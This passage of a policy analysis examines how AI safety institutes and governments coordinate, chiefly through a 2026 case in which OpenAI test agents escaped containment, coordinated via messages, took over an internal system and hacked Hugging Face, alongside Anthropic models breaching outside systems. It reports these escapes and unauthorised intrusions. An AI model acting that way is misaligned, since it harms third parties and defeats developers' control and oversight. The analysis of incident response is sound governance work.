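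The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore did not show whether British testers had received Mythos 5.1.

### What a permanent secretariat could have changed

The dispute does not seem to have damaged the Network's work. Members had finished their guidance in July, and their joint tests had never depended on unreleased models. The dispute would have been much more serious if the Network had been running a joint test before a release, or if Britain had needed to examine Mythos 5.1 after an incident in another member country.

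A permanent secretariat would have had no more right to the models, because developers share them voluntarily. The White House could just as easily have asked developers to withhold models from an international office, and it might have been more inclined to, since such an office would also serve governments outside the Five Eyes alliance.

Britain also had ways to recover its access that an office would lack. Its ministers could lobby Washington directly, its security services have worked with American ones for decades, and it could arrange for executives to meet the king. A rotating chair held by a smaller country's institute would have been in a weaker position than Britain. If the United States had held the chair, its access would have been safe, but the other nine members would have depended on it to share what it learned.

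A secretariat could have done better only if its members, including the United States, had agreed on terms of access in advance. The White House would then have broken a promise to nine partners by making its request, which is harder to do than suspending a voluntary arrangement with one. Nothing suggests that the American government would have signed such terms in 2026, and the June executive order suggests it would not have.

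A better argument for separating the coordinator from the tester is that a purely administrative coordinator does not need any models, so nobody can put pressure on it by withholding them. Britain does both jobs. In September 2026 it needed a favour from the American government while it was coordinating the Network, whose next subject was AI agents, in which American companies have a large stake. There is no public evidence that Britain changed its position in return, but the other members would have found it hard to tell whether it had, and an impartial coordinator should not have to rely so heavily on their trust. A small secretariat would reduce this problem, though it could do nothing about access to models.

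### The AI summits and the G7's reporting framework

The Network has kept to one subject since 2024, while the AI summits have covered several. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and concentrated on severe risks from the most capable models. South Korea and Britain hosted the second, in Seoul in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. In Seoul, ten governments and the EU also declared that they intended to connect their testing institutes, which led to the Network.

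France, with India as co-chair, called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, dealt largely with development and wider access to the technology. These were reasonable subjects, and they mattered more to many poorer countries than the risks discussed at Bletchley. A permanent secretariat committed to the original British agenda might have excluded these subjects.

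This freedom weakened follow-up. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. Some did and some were late. The summit series had no office to check whether companies had kept their promises, and the French hosts had other priorities.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, continued while the summits' hosts and themes changed. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both, the British institute provided the secretariat, and the timetable did not depend on who hosted the next summit.

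The G7 offers a closer comparison because its presidency also rotates every year. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the OECD tested a questionnaire in which companies explain how they apply the code. The OECD launched the final version in February 2025, under Canada's presidency, and 20 organisations submitted reports in the first round. France took over the presidency in 2026, and throughout these changes companies could deal with the same OECD office and answer the same questions.

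This worked because the OECD already had staff, a website and experience with similar surveys, so the G7 did not have to create an office. The task was also much easier than running a summit or testing a model, because companies describe their own practices and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. The OECD can keep the questionnaire going when a G7 presidency is uninterested, but it cannot make companies fill it in, so it still needs governments to press them.

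## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of coordination

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic took an interest, but they had not agreed beforehand who would coordinate a response. The case therefore shows fairly clearly which response tasks companies and governments take on unprompted and which they leave undone.

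### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers the complaint to law enforcement, and EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* covers the notice to the European Commission. Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the U.S. government's first reaction.

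| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
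| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it. The White House is monitoring the case |
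| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself but could not tell whose agent it was. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed anything. Their sources said the two companies first spoke around 20 July. But according to OpenAI's report, it had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI took three more days to find out that its own agents were behind the attack.

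OpenAI moved quickly once it understood the problem. The alert came just after noon UTC on Sunday, 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. But the alert came eight days after the intrusion began. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that its incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages in early July.

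A European Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models on 30 July. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission later decided the companies' voluntary accounts were not enough and asked both for more detail on security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on the most capable models, was investigating the two companies in mid-October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

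There is no public sign that the Network warned its members, which is unsurprising because its mission does not include incident response.

The most detailed outside investigation was small and private. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. This is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators had access because OpenAI allowed it, and another company could refuse.

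### Australia and Germany

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials disclosed the intrusion about three months later, on 23 September. They may have known for some time before then, so the gap doesn't show who was slow. But the developer was American and the victim was a government that belongs to the Network, so an international coordinator would be meant for this kind of case. When a developer notices such an intrusion first, the foreign government depends on the developer, or the developer's government, to tell it.

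Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four outside security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission confirmed in early September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had found the activity.

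These cases and the early warnings inside OpenAI all occurred between May and July. Anyone who had seen them together might have recognised a pattern before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the German and Australian cases became public only in September.

### Which tasks had no owner

Somebody did a version of all five incident-response tasks in July.

| Task | Who did it in July | Who owned it across borders |
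|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and OpenAI went to the Commission | Nobody |
| Verification | The two companies compared evidence | Nobody |
| Warning | Hugging Face and OpenAI, through public posts and direct messages | Nobody |
| Containment | Hugging Face and OpenAI, each on its own systems | Nobody, and probably no need |
| Review | OpenAI, the METR team and the AI Office | The AI Office for the EU, nobody for other countries |

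OpenAI could contain the agents without joint action because they ran on its own computers. Containment would have been harder if someone had copied the model or if the agents had been running in several countries.

Verification was the most obvious gap. From 16 to 20 July, everyone who read Hugging Face's announcement knew that an AI agent had carried out a sophisticated attack. Only a few developers had models that could do this. Nobody had the job of calling each of these developers to ask it to check its logs, though the calls would probably have taken only a morning.

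The review was thorough but split among organizations with different aims. OpenAI wanted to repair its systems, the METR team wanted to know why the agents behaved as they did, and the AI Office is concerned with EU law. None of them was working on Australia's behalf. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

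### What existing rules require

Rules on reporting AI incidents are new. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in.

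Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents would have covered the July case. The duty begins when a provider puts a model on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the July case was reportable but that future ones may not be. Their argument is helped by the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. If only the prototype had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

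It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be to require a formal report. OpenAI did not send one about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that this happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and that it show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July case might meet parts of that definition, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it meets all of them. They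 object that a government would often need the report to learn whether one was required. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

The American federal government had no such rule in the summer. Its framework for testing models before release lacked guidelines for public incident reporting, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted on 9 September. That changed after Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the response from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up days earlier. The task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional",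 but it set no penalties.

American companies therefore had a duty to report incidents before they had a procedure for doing so. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design one. The task force's recommendations to the president are due by about 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, though Emergent is a software vendor and a weak source for government policy.

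On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more practical, voluntary advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They asked developers to inform the government and the public as well as the parties affected. They also defined a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one, as National Law Review explains. What OpenAI's staff found on 5 July would probably have counted as an incident or a near-miss. The definition of a control incident excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, so a coordinator that accepted only control incidents would miss some serious attacks.

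The OECD has tried to make incident reports from different countries comparable. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 items that describe an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the form. It creates no duty to report and no office that receives reports. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the Commission said it wants its incident monitoring to align with the framework where possible, according to the law firm Freshfields. That guidance does not cover the Article 55 reports on the most capable models.

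### Why a report stops at the border

Each of these rules requires reports to go to the authority that made the rule, but none requires that authority to share them with the rest of the world. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments.

Confidentiality is part of the reason. Incident reports can contain trade secrets or describe unfixed weaknesses, so companies want to know who will read them. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU, provided they have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena point to this as an opportunity for the United States. They complain that some American state laws restrict sharing even the information developers give a state about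 models they use internally, which can leave a report "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" and of little use to anyone else.

Jurisdictions also define reportable incidents differently. An event may be reportable in the European Union but not in California, so an authority that hears nothing from a partner can't tell whether nothing happened or an event fell below the partner's threshold.

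Under these rules, if an American company's agent enters an Australian government website, the company may have to report it to the US federal government, perhaps to California, and possibly to the EU if the same model is on sale there, but not to Australia. The October practices call for the company to tell the website's operator, but they are voluntary and came out after the Medicare case. A company may well tell the victim anyway, as OpenAI told Hugging Face, but other governments with similar websites would still depend on goodwill to find out.

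### The July case under three designs

The following is reasoning from the dates above, not a finding. It assumes that the ten members of the Network had given a coordinator all five response tasks before July 2026, that the coordinator first heard of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement on Thursday 16 July, and that developers answered its questions voluntarily.

On those assumptions, no coordinator could have prevented the break-in, because it had ended three days earlier. At best, a coordinator could have found the responsible developer a few days sooner. That would have had some value, because a good question on 16 or 17 July might have led staff to stop the tests before 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own computers and gained access to its store of passwords and keys.

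If a new rotating chair took over on 1 July, started from nothing and needed three months to learn the job, it would be at about a sixth of full effectiveness by 16 July. Its staff would have one working day before the weekend to find the right person at each large developer. A chair with existing testing agreements, like Britain's institute, could probably manage this. Most others would have to ask the American institute to make the calls, then wait for an answer like everyone else.

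A well-connected chair, by contrast, relies on OpenAI for early access to models, so it might hesitate to ask the company an awkward question on thin evidence. The review would also outlast some terms, since the AI Office's inquiry was still open in mid-October and could easily run into the next chair's term if the chair changed each January.

In a consortium with a duty rota, the officer on duty would need little knowledge of AI to follow an instruction such as "when an unidentified agent attacks, ask every developer on the list to check its logs". That request could go out within hours. The rota would also cover nights and weekends, including Sunday 19 July, when OpenAI got its alert.

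Weekly rotation would cause trouble later in the case. If officers changed every Monday, a new one would take over on 20 July, the day the two companies worked out what had happened. Seven officers would have handled the case by the time the reports appeared on 26 August. The consortium would have to name one person to follow the case to its end, just as the space agencies appoint a project manager for each disaster.

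A permanent secretariat's staff would already have known whom to call, and the same people could have followed the case from July to October. They would have been the most likely to notice in September that the German and Australian cases involved the same developer and the same months. But an office of five or six people working normal hours would have been closed on the weekend OpenAI's alert came in, and keeping one person on duty at all times would take nearly its whole staff.

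A permanent body would have less political weight than a government, so OpenAI might be slower to show it the logs. If its staff needed every member's approval before sending a warning, they could be slower than even the newest rotating chair.

On this reasoning, a rota would do best in the first few days and a secretariat over the following months. The two could be combined. A newly installed chair looks weakest in both periods, although a large institute holding the chair could make up much of the difference.

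The choice of design probably matters less than what developers are required to report. If OpenAI had reported the events of 5 July, any of the three coordinators would have had six days before the break-in began, and could have asked whether it was wise to resume testing on 7 July. The coordinator might still have let testing continue, as OpenAI's own on-call staff did after seeing an alert on 27 June, because an outsider would have had less information than they did.

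### How scientists and governments responded

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI responded with a brief in September. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The panel can help governments work from the same facts, but it has no role in an emergency.

In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body and a registry of AI incidents. A registry would have helped most with the slower problem of the overlapping cases from May to July. It would do little on the day of an attack unless somebody was monitoring it and had permission to send warnings. Hoefer makes a related argument that incident reports, as a shared factual record, would make it easier to deal with the harms that follow.

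The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen how they alert one another about serious incidents and to study a dedicated mechanism for doing so. The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

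The companies' signatures may be more useful than they appear, because OpenAI, if it honours the Call, could warn France or Canada even though the US government did not sign. After the September dispute over British access to new models, it is uncertain whether OpenAI would do so against Washington's wishes. Australia, the only government outside the United States whose systems an OpenAI agent is known to have entered in 2026, would benefit only if the alerts also went to non-signatories.

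### The case that these were engineering failures

Arguably, none of this calls for a new body. OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards for its test, the test environment had flaws that the agents could exploit, and staff did not act on the first alerts. OpenAI says the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Anthropic's three cases were simpler. After the July break-in, it checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that a configuration error had connected some of them to the internet. Its models then got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and unprotected entry points.

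The remedies for such faults are better isolation, better monitoring and staff who know when to stop a test. OpenAI has since blocked the evaluation, begun rebuilding its research systems and written rules on who may halt a test. No international office could have done that work. The longest delay in July was also inside one company. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. When an attack crosses a border, police forces and computer security teams already have contacts abroad.

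This argument is good but incomplete. *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as well as security, meaning that the agents pursued their task in ways nobody wanted. Better security would not remove that cause. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, who was unusually well informed but speaking only for themselves, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

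Engineering failures can also need international coordination. Chernobyl was an engineering failure, and governments responded with a treaty on early notification as well as safer reactors. The engineering argument is a strong objection to a large new organisation with its own investigators, since developers have most of the expertise and all of the logs, but it is a much weaker objection to a staffed telephone line and a rule on who must notify Australia.

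## What experts and governments have proposed

Experts were suggesting who should coordinate the AI institutes long before the July break-in. Three of the most detailed designs date from November 2024 to January 2025, when the Network had barely met and had never changed its leader. They are informed opinion, drawn from other international bodies and talks with officials, but nobody has tried them. In September 2026 the debate widened to whether governments should create a new international institution for advanced AI. Finland, the United States, Britain and China have given quite different answers.

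### Three homes for a secretariat

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, reviewed governments' commitments and existing forms of cooperation shortly before the Network's first meeting. Its article *Safer together* argues that the Network needs a secretariat and compares three kinds:

- a rotating secretariat, which members would run in turn, as in the G7
- a secretariat fixed in one country
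- a secretariat inside an international organisation, such as the United Nations or the OECD

The article does not choose between them. It appeared on OECD.AI, a website run by the OECD, which is one of the possible hosts, though it does describe the drawbacks of that option.

The Future Society expected rotation to stop any one member from dominating, but also to make the Network lose its institutional memory and let its priorities drift. The Network has since changed its leader once, and neither problem was very large. The long vacancy before the change caused more trouble, and none of the three designs made much provision for a vacancy.

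A secretariat based permanently in one country would have good local contacts and could plan years ahead, but other members might see it as biased. The Future Society gives the example of the World Bank, which is based in Washington and by custom has an American president. Britain's role in 2026 has resembled this option, though without any promise that it will last. The British institute has changed its head often, which suggests that a permanent location does not guarantee stable leadership.

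An international organisation could offer legal immunity and an existing way to share costs, for instance in proportion to GDP. The Future Society worried that procedures would be slow, that the most advanced models would get less attention, and that companies would be reluctant to share those models. After its article was published, companies answered the OECD's questionnaire for the G7, so developers are willing to describe their own practices to an international office, but they may not be willing to give it an unreleased model.

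Under a GDP formula, the office would depend heavily on the United States, as the World Health Organization did. The article does not discuss this drawback.

### A British and American core

Just before the same meeting, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), which suggested a small secretariat with both permanent and rotating seats. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent seats, and one to three more seats would rotate among the other core members. The secretariat was meant to help members cooperate without becoming a centre of power itself.

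The number of rotating seats would affect both the balance of votes and how often each member serves. With one rotating seat, Britain and the United States would hold two of the three seats. With three, they would hold two of five, and the rotating members could outvote them if the office ever voted. Assuming one-year terms, each of the eight other members would get a turn every eight years with one rotating seat, or every two years and eight months with three.

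In 2024 it was reasonable to build the office around Britain and the United States, because their officials were already organising the meetings. The choice looks worse now because American involvement fell away within months. The office might have lost half of its permanent core, although a formal seat could have given American officials a reason to stay. Singapore, which helped to lead all three tests, would have had to wait for a rotating seat.

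*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, has the same difficulty. It warns that rotating leadership can be "ineffectual" and proposes that the members who contribute most should have the most say, which it expected to favour the United States and Britain. If contributions were judged by the joint tests since then, Singapore would have as much say as Britain, and the United States would have noticeably less. Microsoft funded the report, which argues that the United States should lead partly because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies. The principle of rewarding work has some merit, but the rule would leave Kenya with little influence however good its ideas were.

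The mixed design is less neutral than it looks. Its staff would represent national institutes, much as diplomats on loan staffed the EU's foreign policy chairs, whose loyalties members doubted. The two permanent members are also home to many of the companies whose models the Network tests. They could still treat everyone equally, but the American representative would have an obvious interest in a dispute about how strictly to test American models.

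Adan and colleagues were more careful about resources than most. They proposed voluntary contributions at first and a formula later, perhaps with outside donors for particular projects. They advised against giving the whole Network access to models before release, for three reasons:

- The information would be too sensitive for members with weak computer security.
- Companies and the two leading institutes would probably prefer to keep their own arrangements.
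- The Network has no means of putting pressure on a company, whereas a government can press the companies on its territory.

The point about pressure has held up best, as the access dispute of September 2026 showed.

### A small team behind changing hosts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published its memo in January 2025. The memo is about the AI summits, so applying it to the Network takes some extrapolation. Velasco and colleagues held a workshop with organisers of earlier summits and compared other international bodies. The 30 authors include scholars at Chinese institutions, two researchers at Google DeepMind, and Duncan Snidal and Ranjit Lall, whose academic work on international organisations is directly relevant. Adan and Guest are also authors, so the memo and the British-American design are not fully independent opinions.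 Not every author agreed with every recommendation.

Under the proposal, a small semi-permanent team would serve several summits in a row, and each host would add its own staff. Hosting would rotate among regions. Within each region, countries could bid, and a core group would choose the winner two years ahead. Successive hosts would form a troika. A committee of core members would maintain a multi-year plan and set the agenda on advanced AI, while the host would set the agenda for a second track on AI in the public interest.

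Two years' notice would be much better than the month or so that Malta had before chairing the OSCE. But governments can change, as happened with the Network's first chair. In a country that votes every four years, a two-year notice period that starts at random has a 50 per cent chance of including an election. Permanent staff could brief new ministers on their predecessors' promises, but couldn't make the ministers want to keep them.

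In January 2025, the memo pointed to the G20's troika, which broke down within a year when the United States excluded South Africa. The memo's design is safer because its semi-permanent team could still hold the files if two hosts stopped cooperating.

The memo's main aim was to keep the summits focused on the most advanced AI, but the meetings in Paris and New Delhi turned to other subjects. This might have been hard to prevent even under the memo's rules, because the host would have kept the final say over what its summit produced.

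The suggested core group has 16 members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not Kenya, which belongs to the Network. Only core members could bid to host or choose the host, so the arrangement would be fairer to China than the Network is, but less fair to Kenya. The memo also proposes including leading AI companies in the discussions on advanced AI, perhaps as observers. Their knowledge would be useful, but they would be helping to shape the rules that apply to them.

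### The OECD as host

Velasco and colleagues note briefly in their memo that trust in a secretariat may depend on who belongs to its host organisation, and that China does not belong to the OECD. This is a serious objection to housing a secretariat for the summits there, since they want China in the core group. Chinese officials would have to rely on an office whose parent organisation they have no part in governing.

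China isn't a member of the Network, but Singapore and Kenya are, and neither of them belongs to the OECD. An OECD secretariat would therefore raise the same concern for them that the memo raised for China.

The Financial Action Task Force suggests a way around this. Its secretariat is inside the OECD, yet China joined the task force in 2007 and held its presidency in 2019–20. An AI network could ask for the same terms, which might be enough for shared files and meeting papers. Chinese officials would probably be warier of an office that held details of unfixed weaknesses in Chinese models, and American officials would feel the same about an office in China.

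A UN host would solve the membership problem by including everyone, but it would make confidentiality harder. The Future Society advised the Network to work with the UN selectively and protect its own technical independence. Adan and colleagues thought China might join as a non-voting associate, or that individual Chinese research centres could take part as observers.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

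President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway reopened the question at the UN's New York headquarters on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. It asks governments and regional organisations to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain levels of capability.

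Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, including those of five Network members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea of exploring an institution.

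The call is a statement of intent that doesn't specify a host, funder or voting rule, or define the capability levels. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's model would offer answers on funding and voting, since its members pay set contributions and no single government can veto the decisions of its 35-member board.

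The atomic agency is a weaker precedent for verifying AI. Nuclear inspectors count and seal physical material that is hard to make or hide, but anyone with enough storage can copy an AI model, and its developer can make it more capable after an inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union also joined the agency at the start, whereas the two leading AI powers did not join this call.

A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, proposes an independent technical body, mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism. The article's most useful detail is a voting rule from the OECD's anti-bribery convention, under which members approve a report on a country by "consensus minus one". No single government, including the one under review, can block the report.

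For AI, this rule would stop the developer's home government from suppressing a finding on its own, but that government could still do so with one dependable ally. In a ten-member network, nine members would have to agree, so any two could block a finding. The rule also suits reports better than alerts, because nine governments may take days to reply.

The same article questions whether an AI body would bring together the right people. Banking supervisors cooperate well in their Basel committee because they do roughly the same job at home, but according to the article, AI has no equivalent group. This seems too pessimistic about testing, since CSIS listed nine functions of the institutes in 2024 and found that most planned to perform the same seven. The objection is stronger for enforcement, because only the EU's AI Office was to investigate breaches of the law.

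### A network without a centre

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, supports the call's demands for testing but doubts the need for a new institution. His model is the internet, where separate organisations write technical standards, hand out blocks of addresses and manage domain names, and none is in charge of the whole.

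Komaitis's account of internet security is closer to incident response. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet, and nobody coordinated the first response. A coordination centre opened soon afterwards in the United States, but it did not become a world authority. Response teams multiplied in companies, universities and governments, and in 1990 some founded FIRST, a forum for exchanging information. He concludes that governments should build expertise close to where problems occur and then connect it. An evaluator in Nairobi may notice a risk involving language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

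Some events of 2026 support him. The victim detected the July attack, and outside researchers documented the agents' activity on the German wiki. More people with such skills, in more places, would probably find more incidents. But nobody connected the German, Australian and American cases while they were happening. Even good local teams don't make such connections unless each sends its findings to someone who compares them.

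Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, so he adds common standards, ways to share sensitive information, accreditation for institutes and controlled access to models. Somebody would have to administer the accreditation and decide who gets access.

The internet's organisations also have permanent staff. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, employs several hundred people and worked under a contract with the American government until 2016. The first incident response centre depended on American defence money. Komaitis makes a good case for several centres with narrow duties, but gives much less reason to think that any of them could do without an office.

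The institutes' unequal funding is another obstacle. CSIS put most of their budgets at around $10 million a year in 2024, compared with about $65 million for Britain's. A distributed system leaves each country to pay for its own expertise, so it would be weakest in the countries with the least money. A July 2026 article for the Atlantic Council instead proposes regional networks, which could share staff and knowledge of local languages. It also argues that shared formats for incident reports need not wait for political agreement. Such formats are among the cheapest proposals to try.

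### Washington's refusal

The American government has consistently opposed a global body. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that another official offered partnerships between market economies as an alternative in June. Kratsios repeated the rejection at the UN Security Council on 23 September, two days after the Finnish and Norwegian launch.

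In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested that rapid progress towards global governance might become feasible only in a crisis. The July attack brought new offers of cooperation from other governments but did not change the American position, perhaps because the crisis was too small.

Kratsios argues that each country's elected representatives should make its rules. He said he supported international dialogue so long as it did not turn into governance, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The principle is reasonable for harms that stay within one country, but it is harder to apply to a case like the Medicare intrusion. Australia's parliament can regulate what the company sells in Australia, but it has little control over a test running on the company's computers in the United States.

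Despite the refusal, Washington might still accept a secretariat with a few staff who kept test files and contact lists but couldn't set rules. The American institute still belongs to the Network and has used it to promote American testing methods. Washington would find it much harder to accept an institution with powers of verification, and without American consent, that institution's inspectors would see only what American developers chose to show them. The EU is an exception because its law already lets it demand information about models sold there.

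The United States and China announced a bilateral AI dialogue on 26 September, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. IPS Journal says the two countries are reportedly trying to set up their own emergency channel. If they do, it could carry the most serious warnings, and other governments would hear only what the two chose to pass on.

### Britain's year in the G20 chair

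Britain did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch. Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead plans to pursue his global principles and standards through the G20 presidency in 2027. He also offered the British institute's expertise at a meeting in November, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The G20 has one advantage over the Network: both the United States and China belong to it. Its drawback is a lack of continuity, since it has no secretariat and Britain will chair it for only one year. South Korea is due to follow in 2028, so the troika during Britain's year should consist of the United States, Britain and South Korea, all Network members. That could make the handover on AI unusually smooth, provided the United States cooperates.

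Britain can pay for the meetings and draw on a well-funded institute, so resources should not be a problem in 2027, but neutrality may be. If Britain also remains the Network's coordinator, it will be drafting the Network's technical guidance and the G20's political principles at the same time. Singapore and Kenya belong to neither the G20 nor the OECD, so they would have no vote on principles that their own institutes might later have to apply.

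The G20 works by consensus, and President Trump has already rejected global rules. Burnham may have to settle for something modest, such as a common form for incident reports. Such an agreement would still need an office to maintain it after December 2027.

### An organisation in Shanghai

China's plan is the furthest advanced. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Business Times notes that no G7 or EU country signed. Kazakhstan's president later signed the Finnish and Norwegian call too, so governments do not have to treat the two initiatives as rivals.

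By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The agreement may already be in force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement, so the article may conflate the two.

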